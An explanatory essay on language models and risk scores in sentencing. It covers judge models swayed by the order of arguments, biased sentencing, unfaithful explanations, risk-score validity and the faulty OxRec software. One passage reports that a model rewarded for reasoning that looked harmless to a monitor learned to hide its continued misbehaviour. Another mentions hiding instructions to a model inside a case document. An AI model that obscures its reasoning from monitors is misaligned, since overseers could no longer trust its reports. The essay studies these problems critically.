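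The order of the arguments also affected the outcome. The researchers reran the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, swapping which party and argument came first. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the six large commercial set-ups. Some of this is ordinary randomness, since the same six departed from their usual answer 3% to 11% of the time when they decided without any arguments. But for nearly all the judges, changing the order had a larger effect than randomness.

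Legal content seems to have helped persuade the judges. When an advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had seen the real lawyers' arguments, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups. Its advantage was usually small, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The judges were also generally easier to persuade in American cases, where they presumably knew more law, than in Irish ones. There would be little reason to expect this difference if style alone had persuaded them, though it was statistically significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons.

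The model judges may also have been responding to something that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, although the models consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their rankings are an unreliable standard. The study had no human judges to compare with the models, and good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too.

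These trials measured decisions, not whether the reasons given for them were true. Suttle and Lillis noticed, however, that the party a model named on its last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. A human reader would catch that contradiction. If the order of the arguments tipped the decision but the opinion discusses only the law, the opinion is harder to question because no sentence in it looks wrong.

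### Details that should make no difference

Two further studies changed details that should be irrelevant. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models directly on sentencing. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online, to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out crimes for which the law might make a detail relevant. A defendant's occupation, for example, can properly matter in a bribery case.

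They looked for three faults. A model is inconsistent if its sentence changes when an irrelevant detail changes. It is biased if the changes tend to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for men. It has imbalanced inaccuracy if its sentences are further from those of real judges for one group than for another. Suppose real judges give both men and women 150 months. A model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because it is off by 50 months for both.

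Hu and colleagues found all three faults across the models. The bias was strongest for personal characteristics, and newer or larger models were not significantly fairer. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased. This may be because the real sentences contained some of the same biases, which an accurate model would reproduce.

This study examined sentences but not the explanations for them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) examined both decisions and explanations, but its "judges" were language models that graded writing rather than deciding legal cases. Six models chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories, and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels and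 asked again.

In the most extreme result for the date labels, swapping them changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first story by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Across all labels and models, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. The explanations mentioned the label about 2% of the time for stories and 10% for factual answers, so a reader who trusted them would have missed most of the influence.

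But when the labels described the writers of the factual answers as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned this in 76% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 58%. Labels for the writer's gender had little effect on any model. Labels for ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects, yet Qwen mentioned them in 46% of its explanations of factual answers. So an explanation can also be unfaithful by citing something that made almost no difference.

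These were older models, and the task made faithful explanations less likely. The instructions listed the choice before the reason, so the models probably wrote their reasons only after choosing. A court that asks a model for a sentence before an explanation risks the same problem. Asking for the reasoning first is better, but the Strasbourg results show that it isn't enough.

### The argument against relying on written reasoning

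Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer without further checks. They set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Suppose a model writes that the invented defendant's four convictions show that community sentences have failed, and concludes that he should serve three years. On their argument, further checks are needed before anyone treats that reasoning as the explanation for the three-year sentence.

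- **Causal relevance:** each step has to make a difference. If somebody edits the reasoning to say that community sentences have worked well for him and the model still answers "three years", that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer has to come from the reasoning. This fails if the model took "three years" from the prosecutor's submission and worked backwards.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning has to include every important influence, so it must mention the prosecutor's figure if that played a part.
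- **Soundness:** the reasoning has to follow proper standards, which here means the law.

An appeal court can check soundness by reading the opinion, but it would have to experiment on the model to check the other three conditions, which even a legally perfect opinion can fail.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers put an answer into the question as a hint and check whether the model admits using it. In one that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, did so only 7% of the time. Training in reasoning seems to help, but the result also depends heavily on the test, since DeepSeek-R1's rate differed so much between the two experiments. All these models are now old, and some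 researchers think tests of this kind exaggerate the problem.

Models also make mistakes in their reasoning and correct them without saying so. One might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step. The final answer is right, but it can't have come from the written steps. In a sentencing opinion, the equivalent would be to count five convictions in one paragraph, then give the proper sentence for the correct number, four, in the next.

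Barez and colleagues think that a language model's written reasoning can be incomplete partly because of how the model works. A model carries out many calculations at once, and several may lead to the same answer, but written reasoning can present only one line of thought at a time. If it describes only one route to the answer, it may be true but incomplete.

The condition of causal relevance is also harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the defendant's record and an offence committed on bail would each have been enough for a prison sentence. Deleting either one from the model's reasoning would leave the sentence unchanged, so anyone who tested the reasons by removing one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Editing the reasoning can also produce text unlike anything the model would normally write, and the model's response to such text may reveal little about how it usually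 decides.

### What a reviewer can still check

The best reply is that even imperfect reasoning gives a reviewer something to check. Like a judge's reasons, it can reveal a factual mistake, and a judge can look up a statute it cites and find that it has been repealed. Neither check requires knowing how the model works. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring.

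Written reasoning is much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the model writes that it is adding a year to the prison term because the defendant is a foreigner, the judge has good reason to reject the sentence, but she learns very little about whether his nationality made a difference if the model doesn't mention it.

Defenders also argue that on difficult tasks a model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text must be part of the calculation. This is a good argument for some legal work, such as adding up several prison sentences, some of which overlap, and subtracting time already served. A model may need to write down the steps to get that total right. The argument is weaker for choosing between three years and four, because a model could settle on a number as soon as it has read the file, then write a page of supporting considerations. Barez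 and colleagues say that researchers should measure faithfulness separately for each task, and nobody should assume that a result for arithmetic holds for sentencing.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A company could get a similar result by accident if it trained a legal model on whether judges approved of the model's opinions. If judges disliked opinions that mentioned a defendant's poverty, the model might stop mentioning it but still be influenced by it.

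A court that wants to use a language model's written reasoning as a check should ask the supplier whether it trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. If the supplier did, reasoning that raises no concerns is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Whether a sound opinion is enough

Even a sound opinion may have had no part in causing the verdict. Volokh's persuasion test would accept such an opinion, because a consideration can justify a sentence without having caused it. In some cases that seems right. If the maximum sentence is two years and the model gives two years for an offence that plainly deserves the maximum, the defendant loses little if the model's actual reasoning was odd, because anyone can check the sentence against the law and different reasoning should have produced the same result.

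Most sentencing leaves more room than that, and a capable model, like Volokh's imagined program, could probably defend several different sentences. The order effects that Suttle and Lillis found suggest that the order of the arguments could determine which one it chooses. If the model chose four years over three because the prosecutor argued last, no court would accept that reason, but an appeal court would find nothing wrong with the opinion.

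Unequal treatment is just as hard to find in a single opinion. If the model added six months to a man's sentence because of his ethnicity, its opinion could still discuss only his offence and record. The fault would appear only in a comparison like the one Hu and colleagues made.

Barez and colleagues give three arguments for demanding faithful reasons from a model even though humans, including judges, also rationalise. People in important roles face cross-examination and other outside checks, developers can train a model, even by accident, to hide what drives its answers, and examining a model's internal workings violates nobody's privacy. The first argument is weak for judges, since lawyers can't normally cross-examine a judge about how she reached her decision. The third is stronger, since courts put up with uncertainty about a judge's real motives partly because they have no acceptable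 way to remove it.

A court could therefore test a sound opinion by running the case again, once without a fact that the opinion calls decisive and once with the arguments in the opposite order. If the sentence changes in the first test but not in the second, the court has some evidence that the opinion describes what mattered, although an influence that nobody thought to test could still have affected the result. If reversing the order changes the sentence from three years to four, the judge has sound opinions for two different sentences and must decide the sentence herself.

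## Whether accuracy can justify trust without reasons

A court that can't get a faithful explanation of a model's output might decide that it doesn't need one. People take medicines without knowing how they work, and a judge could similarly trust a model with a good enough record. Whether the record justifies that trust depends on what it measures, because a model can accurately predict who will be rearrested without correctly determining what sentence anyone should receive.

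### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting as if it will work. Louisiana's parole committee relies on the TIGER score because the law requires it, whatever its members think of the score. Trusting a score also means being content to rely on it without checking each result. A score is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. A judge can trust an untrustworthy score because it looks scientific, or distrust a trustworthy one because relying on it once embarrassed her.

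Some philosophers reserve "trust" for people. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people who trust someone risk betrayal, not just the disappointment they risk when they rely on a thing. A judge who promises to read the file and doesn't has betrayed the defendant, whereas a faulty thermometer only disappoints its owner. On this view nobody can fully trust a risk formula, although they can trust the people who built and maintain it. The argument from accuracy needs only the weaker kind of trust, which is being content to rely on the model without checking.

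### The argument from accuracy

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reasonably rely on drugs and instruments whose workings they don't understand.
2. This is reasonable because careful tests have shown that the drugs and instruments work.
3. Careful tests can show in the same way that a sentencing model works.
4. A court can therefore reasonably rely on such a model without knowing its reasons.

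The strongest argument for trusting a model on accuracy alone comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is certain even now why lithium steadies people's moods. Some treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. A hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic model because its staff can follow it may be making a similar mistake. If the opaque model would have found ten more tumours in every thousand scans, the hospital's choice leaves those tumours undetected.

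Doctors' judgment is also opaque, and often worse than they think. London says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that something similar is true of people who predict reoffending.

Careful defenders of this view want regulators to approve each model only for the task it has been tested on. They also want developers to test it on several data sets and compare it with what doctors already do, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. A well-known case shows why the task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But using the prediction to decide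 who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger.

Critics within medicine reply that patients' outcomes depend on what the doctor does, not on the model alone. A doctor might make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that she understands. Only a test of doctors working with each model could settle that, and the same is true of judges.

The comparison between drugs and risk scores is also weaker because a patient usually takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, while a defendant can't refuse a longer sentence, which mostly benefits other people. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a score than for a painkiller, but it doesn't show that no evidence could be strong enough. The third premise is much harder to defend.

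### What a good record measures

Rearrests and reconvictions are proxies for crimes, and their rates depend partly on policing. Suppose that in each of two districts, 300 of every 1,000 people released commit a new offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest half of the 300, but in the second they arrest a third, so the rearrest rates are 15% and 10%. A model that predicts exactly these rates is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, but it rates people in the first district as 50% riskier even though they are no more likely to offend.

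A validation study would not reveal the problem, because it would use the same arrests. Counting convictions instead removes some arrests of innocent people, but it also misses more offences that were committed but couldn't be proved. If the police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, the predicted percentages would be too low but the ranking of defendants would still be right. We can't tell from arrest records alone whether they do.

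Courts also never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge jails almost every defendant who turns up drunk, and nobody records who was drunk. A model trained on the people the judge released may predict that men with two convictions will rarely get into trouble. This is true of the sober men but not the drunk ones, and the model will still have an excellent record on the defendants who were released. The mistake would come to light only if courts started releasing the drunk ones too.

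Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in New York by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Sentencing raises a further difficulty because prison may change people for better or worse. Most prisoners are eventually released, and the police record their later arrests, but those records don't show what they would have done on a community sentence.

A risk score can also be right about a defendant without being much use for deciding what to do with him. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that most scores predict what will happen if the court does nothing, which says nothing about whether stepping in would help. Their example is cash bail, where a defendant has to deposit money to be released before trial. They divide defendants into four types:

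- those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail ("safe")
- those whom cash bail would keep out of trouble ("preventable")
- those who would get into trouble only if the court imposed it ("backlash")
- those who would get into trouble either way ("hopeless").

An ordinary risk score can't separate the second type from the fourth. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would reduce the chance to 10% for one of them and leave it at 40% for the other. A score of 40% is accurate for both, but a judge who relies on it to impose bail lowers the risk in only one case. The judge would be using a prediction about one course of action to choose between two, which is the same mistake as sending the asthma patients home. The proposed remedy is a score that covers both courses of action and accounts for how bad each result would be.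 Imai and colleagues set out the mathematics for such a score but have not built one for courts.

### Sentences without a right answer

A model that predicted crime perfectly could still recommend unjust sentences, because a sentence also has to reflect how serious the offence was, how much harm it did and how far the defendant was to blame. Researchers can check the model's predictions against later arrests, but they have no comparable data for checking whether three years in prison was a just sentence.

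A developer could instead compare a model's sentences with those of real judges, as Hu and colleagues did. This comparison is useful, but it measures agreement with judges rather than whether the sentences are right. If judges have been too harsh on one group for decades, a model that is also too harsh on that group can score well. This may be why the more accurate models in that study tended to be more biased. The silent oracle seemed to avoid this problem only because the story assumed that its sentences were right.

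A model's accuracy can therefore support a claim about how many people like the invented defendant will reoffend, but it does not show that he should serve three years, which somebody still has to justify.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A good average record also does not show whether the model is right about a particular person. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) asked how much a defendant's prediction depends on which of several similarly accurate models an agency chooses. They used ProPublica's COMPAS data and built their own simple formulas to predict, yes or no, whether a defendant would be rearrested, so the results do not describe COMPAS itself.

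Their most accurate formula misclassified 32.7% of the people used to build it and 33.4% of a separate test group. They then looked for other formulas whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. One of these gave a different prediction for about 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one of these formulas gave a different prediction. An agency could reasonably have chosen another of these formulas, and for nearly half the defendants that choice could have decided whether they counted as likely reoffenders.

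The disagreement is possible because the formulas make so many mistakes. When two yes-or-no predictions about a person conflict, one must be wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed the two formulas' combined errors. Formulas that are each wrong about 5% of people can disagree about at most 10%, while formulas that are each wrong about a third could in theory disagree about two-thirds.

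Marx and colleagues repeated the exercise on seven other sets of recidivism and pretrial data. Overall, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, conflicting predictions affected 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Adding a second criterion doesn't necessarily settle which formula to choose. When the researchers looked for formulas that were about equally accurate for African-Americans and others, 102 were still within one percentage point of the best.

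For someone as close to a cut-off as the invented defendant, a rival formula with one slightly different weight could change the label, but a judge who saw both percentages would realise that they barely differed. Percentages can differ much more than that. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models make the same yes-or-no predictions about everyone, but one gives a particular case 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%. An agency that compared only the yes-or-no predictions would think the models interchangeable.

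Human judges also disagree, and a defendant can't choose his judge, but an agency can measure disagreement between formulas in advance, while it can rarely have twenty judges decide the same case. Marx and colleagues want developers to report conflicting predictions as routinely as they report error rates. They also suggest that when predictions conflict, an agency could use the one more favourable to the person, or use no model at all. Using the more favourable prediction would suit a court well, because a prediction that depends on an arbitrary choice of formula is a poor reason for extra time in prison.

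### Records that go out of date

A test result applies to the version tested. If a drug company changes the active ingredient in a pill, it can't rely on the old trials. Similarly, when a supplier retrains a risk model, or keeps a product's name but replaces the language model behind it, the earlier record is only weak evidence about the new version.

A model can also go out of date without changing, as OGRS3 probably did between 2002 and 2018. A judge who wants to rely on a model's record of accuracy needs to know which version was tested, when and on whom.

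### What judges do with a score

An accurate score can improve decisions only if judges use it well. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) say that the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them". Hardly anyone had measured this before then, and Stevenson complains in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that the debate was mostly about what ought to happen.

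Stevenson's study covered more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Total releases rose much less than releases without bail, and missed court dates and pretrial crime increased.

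The study shows that a change in the law can alter judges' behaviour temporarily. It isolates the effect of the score less well, because it compares periods before and after the law, and anything else that changed in Kentucky at the time could have contributed. It also does not show that judges were wrong to depart from the scores, since they may have had good reasons in individual cases.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines sentencing itself, in Virginia, where the state gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies (the more serious crimes). According to the paper's 2019 version, judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the study found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, and judges seemed to use the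 scores less over time.

Judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose scores were high largely because they were young. A judge who thinks that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old is pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, not making a bad prediction. Her leniency would look like a mistake if accuracy were the only aim.

The Virginia results don't show what would have happened if judges had followed every score, or whether the sentences were fairer. They are also averages across judges, and *Judging Risk* found that use of the scores in Virginia was highly variable and that the judges surveyed were divided about them. The same score could therefore affect two defendants very differently, depending on the courtroom.

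In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied bail decisions where judges had overridden an algorithm. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. This is good evidence against assuming that a human check improves accuracy. It is also a reason to find out what the successful judges noticed, because an agency that forced every judge to follow the algorithm would lose the benefit of that knowledge.

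### Two randomised trials

The best way to find out whether a score helps is to assign scores to cases at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a Harvard-led trial that did this with the PSA, the pretrial instrument with the published points table. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge at the bail hearing received the PSA scores and a recommendation in about half of these cases, and neither in the rest.

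Randomisation also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Random assignment should make the groups alike, so about the same number in each, X, would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. Without the score, the judge releases 600 of these people without bail and imposes it unnecessarily on the other X − 600. With the score, she releases 620 and imposes bail unnecessarily on X − 620. Nobody knows X, but it cancels out when we subtract one number from the other, which shows that 20 fewer people face unnecessary bail with the score.

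In the real trial, the score made little difference. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it. Her decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when she couldn't see it and 75.5% when she could, so it influenced some individual decisions. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often she was wrong, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky.

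Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, more often than the judge imposed it. Because nobody had followed the PSA automatically, they could calculate only upper and lower limits for its error rate. Even so, following it would clearly have led to unnecessary bail for more people. For violent crime, anyone who thinks an unnecessary bail decision is at least about a third as bad as a missed offence should prefer the judge alone to the PSA alone.

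They then gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model with public weights, and told it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. A newer model, or one that could read the whole file, might perform differently. Llama 3 explained every answer in detail, as the researchers had asked, but a judge who read only the explanations would not have seen the error rate.

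These figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. They also depend on the assumption that seeing scores in some cases didn't affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who had learned from the scores might have applied the lesson in cases without them too, which would make the scores look less useful than they were.

Imai and colleagues report different results from a second trial, held in four Utah counties, which covered 9,855 cases and again counted only first arrests. Utah judges made the first bail decision from written files, without a hearing, and were harsher than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases without a score, the judge required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. With the score, the figure fell to 46.1%. Among only the cases where the PSA favored release, judges required cash bail in about 80% without the score and about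 72% with it.

Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new arrest. Imai and colleagues ran the comparison with many values for this. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the better the decisions with the PSA looked, and for some values the comparison was inconclusive. The outcome measured was again an arrest or citation, not a proven crime.

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than judges' decisions in Utah. Its scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each area has its own rules for turning them into recommendations, and the judges and defendants differ too. A court elsewhere therefore couldn't use either trial to predict how the PSA would affect its own decisions. Both trials also concern bail, where the judge is mainly making a prediction, so they don't show whether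 a score would improve prison sentences, which have other aims.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. The judges in Kentucky and Virginia mostly drifted away from the models' advice, but over-reliance is a serious risk for staff who have little time or who doubt their own ability. Dutch probation staff heard that their own judgment was no better than chance. Experiments suggest that explanations often don't help, although they ought to show people where the model has gone wrong.

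In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran several experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked and others saw only its estimates. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

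*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people use a model's advice. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a model about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

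Explanations can work better when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve, along with a model's suggested exit. On harder mazes, an explanation that people could quickly check against the picture reduced over-reliance on the model. A risk score can't be checked this way, because nobody can know in advance whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation that lists the defendant's convictions can help the judge catch a clerical error, but not a bad prediction.

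*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that are only approximately right can still improve a doctor's practical understanding of an opaque system and make the doctor and system more accurate together. The same could be true in court, but it would need testing with judges and real case files.

None of these experiments used judges, but Green and Chen (2019) did use a legal task, in which 554 online workers predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Even with a risk score to help them, the workers predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate either the score or their own predictions were. They also raised their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones.

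Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) did test judges, but with risk information rather than explanations. They gave 340 judges a written case in which the defendant was either poor or relatively well off, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the well-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. The judges had no real defendant in front of them, but the result still suggests that accurate information can have unequal effects depending on what a judge already thinks.

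### How fair people find a hearing before a machine

A legal system also needs people to accept its decisions, so it matters how a machine's decision seems to those affected. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings they read about. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the person affected had a hearing, and how easy the decision was to understand.

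People generally thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. A hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons an AI judge that offered them seemed no less fair than a human who didn't. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough, and less because they believed humans would understand the person being judged better. If so, evidence that a machine was more accurate might persuade many people to accept it.

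The participants were reading about other people's cases, and someone facing four years in prison might feel differently. Their ratings also measure whether people trust a procedure, not whether it is trustworthy. A court that uses a machine for sentencing could improve such ratings by adding a polite hearing and a clearly written decision, without making its sentences more accurate or just.

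## How errors and tampering go unnoticed

A court that relies on a model's good record assumes that today's scores come from the same model. A programmer's mistake or a deliberate change to the model can make that assumption false, yet the judge still receives a percentage and a label that look normal.

### Tampering, error, bias and gaming

Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its inputs or its reported output. Suppose the approved version of the invented formula gives drug misuse a weight of 0.5, and a programmer enters 0.6. This is an error if she misread the number, and tampering if she wanted to raise people's scores. Defendants get the same wrong scores in both cases, and nobody can tell from the 0.6 alone which it was.

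A change that somebody had the authority to make isn't tampering, however harmful it is. If a ministry announces that "high" will now start at 45% instead of 50%, people can criticise the policy or challenge it in court. An official who quietly makes the same change in the software because she wants more people in prison has tampered with the cut-off. Calvin Alexander lost his hearing because Louisiana's legislature made the TIGER score binding, but the legislature did so openly and by law.

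Bias is a systematic tendency to treat one group worse than another. Tampering or a mistake can cause it, but it often comes from an approved design. OxRec, the Dutch instrument, uses the defendant's income and a score for his neighbourhood. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the Dutch human rights institute regards both as probable stand-ins for race or nationality, so an agency needs a strong justification for using them. The probation service used them openly, and the dispute is about whether the approved formula was fair.

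A defendant games a questionnaire when he gives answers meant to lower his score, for example by denying that he uses drugs. He may be lying, but officials asked him the question and it is their job to check the answer. If he paid a clerk to delete one of his convictions, he would be tampering with the inputs. Similarly, a lawyer who argues persuasively to a language model is doing her job, even if the model is too easily persuaded. She would be tampering if she hid an instruction to the model in a document, because nobody authorized her to instruct it.

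### Who could tamper, and where

Several people handle a model or its output before a judge sees the result, and each has access to different parts.

| Part | What a tamperer would change | Who could most easily do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The past cases used to work out the weights | The vendor, or an agency that supplies the records |
| Weights | How much each fact counts | The vendor, or an insider who maintains the software |
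| Cut-offs | Where "medium" and "high" begin | An official or insider who controls the settings |
| Inputs | The facts or documents about one person | An official who fills in the form, or a party to the case |
| Reported output | The percentage or label that the judge reads | Anyone who can edit the report before the judge gets it |

A change to the training data, weights or cut-offs can affect thousands of people. Changing one person's inputs or reported output affects only that person's case, but an auditor who tested only the model would miss it because the model is unchanged.

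An outside intruder could reach any of these parts by breaking into the right computer, which is a realistic worry for criminal justice agencies. An outside commission examined how the Dutch prosecution service had handled a July 2025 breach of its computer systems, according to *Reactie op het rapport ICT-inbreuk Openbaar Ministerie* (2026), 1848.nl's copy of a government letter to the Dutch parliament. The prosecution service is separate from the probation service, which runs OxRec.

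A change is undetected if nobody has found it, perhaps because nobody looked, and undetectable if no practical test would find it. The faults in OxRec went undetected for about seven years, although anyone with the software and the published formula could have found them.

### Three faults in OxRec

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, uses thirteen facts about a person to estimate their chance of any reoffending and of violent reoffending within one year and within two years. For any reoffending, "medium" risk starts at 30% and "high" at 50%, as in the invented formula. Researchers at the University of Oxford published the tool in 2016, after fitting its weights to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch probation service began using it in 2018 and applied it about 44,000 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The formula and its weights were public, and each fact simply raised or lowered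 the score.

In 2025 the justice inspectorate compared the service's software with the published formula. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* describes three faults, all present since 2018:

1. The software swapped two formulas, one for people who had been in detention and one for people who had not. This made the scores too low for the first group and too high for the second.
2. It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained.
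3. For general reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the scores of people who misused drugs too low.

No tampering came to light in this case. The inspectorate describes all three errors as defects and does not suggest that anyone introduced them deliberately.

The first two faults partly cancelled each other out. The software assigned a man who had spent three months in detention to the wrong group, then used the wrong formula for that group, which happened to be the right one for him. Fixing only the swapped formulas would therefore have made his correct score wrong. The probation service fixed the swap in autumn 2025, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the inspectorate. It is unclear from the response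 whether the service corrected the other fault at the same time.

The wrong drug weight probably distorted scores less than the swap did. In the kind of formula OxRec uses, a weight of 0.571 multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by about 1.77, and a weight of 0.512 multiplies it by about 1.67. On its own, using the lower weight would reduce a correct score of 40% to roughly 38%. The inspectorate attributes the larger errors for general reoffending to the swap, because the two formulas differ more there than for violent reoffending.

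### What the 21% measures

To measure the effect, the inspectorate's staff listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one they calculated the risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did. The two percentages always differed, though sometimes by too little to show after rounding. For general reoffending, the risk label was wrong for about 21% of the combinations (too low for 14.4% and too high for 6.7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong for about 6%.

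These are shares of possible combinations, and the method described in the report does not adjust for how common each combination is among real people. Suppose there were only two combinations, one describing 900 people who all got the right label and the other describing 100 people who all got the wrong one. Half of the combinations would have the wrong label, but only 10% of the people would. The simulation therefore doesn't support applying the 21% to 43,500 scores a year to estimate how many people got the wrong label. The real number could be higher or lower than the figure of about 9,200 a year that this calculation gives.

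The 21% also includes more than the three software faults. The Dutch version of OxRec leaves out two facts that the original used, migration background and severe mental illness. It gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one, and it treats everyone as free of severe mental illness. The inspectorate counted the effects of both omissions as errors. This is reasonable for mental illness, since leaving it out makes some people's scores too low. It is odder for migration background, which the probation service left out because using it would have broken the constitutional ban on discrimination. Part of the 21% therefore measures the difference from a formula the service could not lawfully have used.

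The way the simulation counted cases probably exaggerates the effect of leaving out mental illness. If every combination counts once, about half of them describe someone with a severe mental illness. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, puts the real figure at no more than 3% in comparable groups.

For the same reason, the direction of the errors is less certain than the headlines suggested. The swap made scores too high for people who had not been in detention. If such people are more common among the probation service's clients than among the simulated combinations, more than 6.7% of clients were overrated.

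### "A quarter" and "1 percent"

In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gave the public a larger figure, announcing that the risk had been wrong in about a quarter of "recommendations". It did not show how it calculated this. Most likely, someone rounded 21% up. The figure may instead cover every combination with at least one wrong label, general or violent, which would come to between 21% and 27%. Either way, the word "recommendations" is misleading, because the inspectorate had tested combinations of answers, not the advice that probation officers gave.

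Struijs, a member of parliament, asked the government about the quarter. The state secretary for justice replied in writing with the report's figures of 21% and 6% (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026).

Fazel thought even these overstated the problem. In an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he wrote that the errors came from the local software, which the developers had not been involved in. His team had simulated 100,000 people and found that predicted risk differed by about 1 percent on average.

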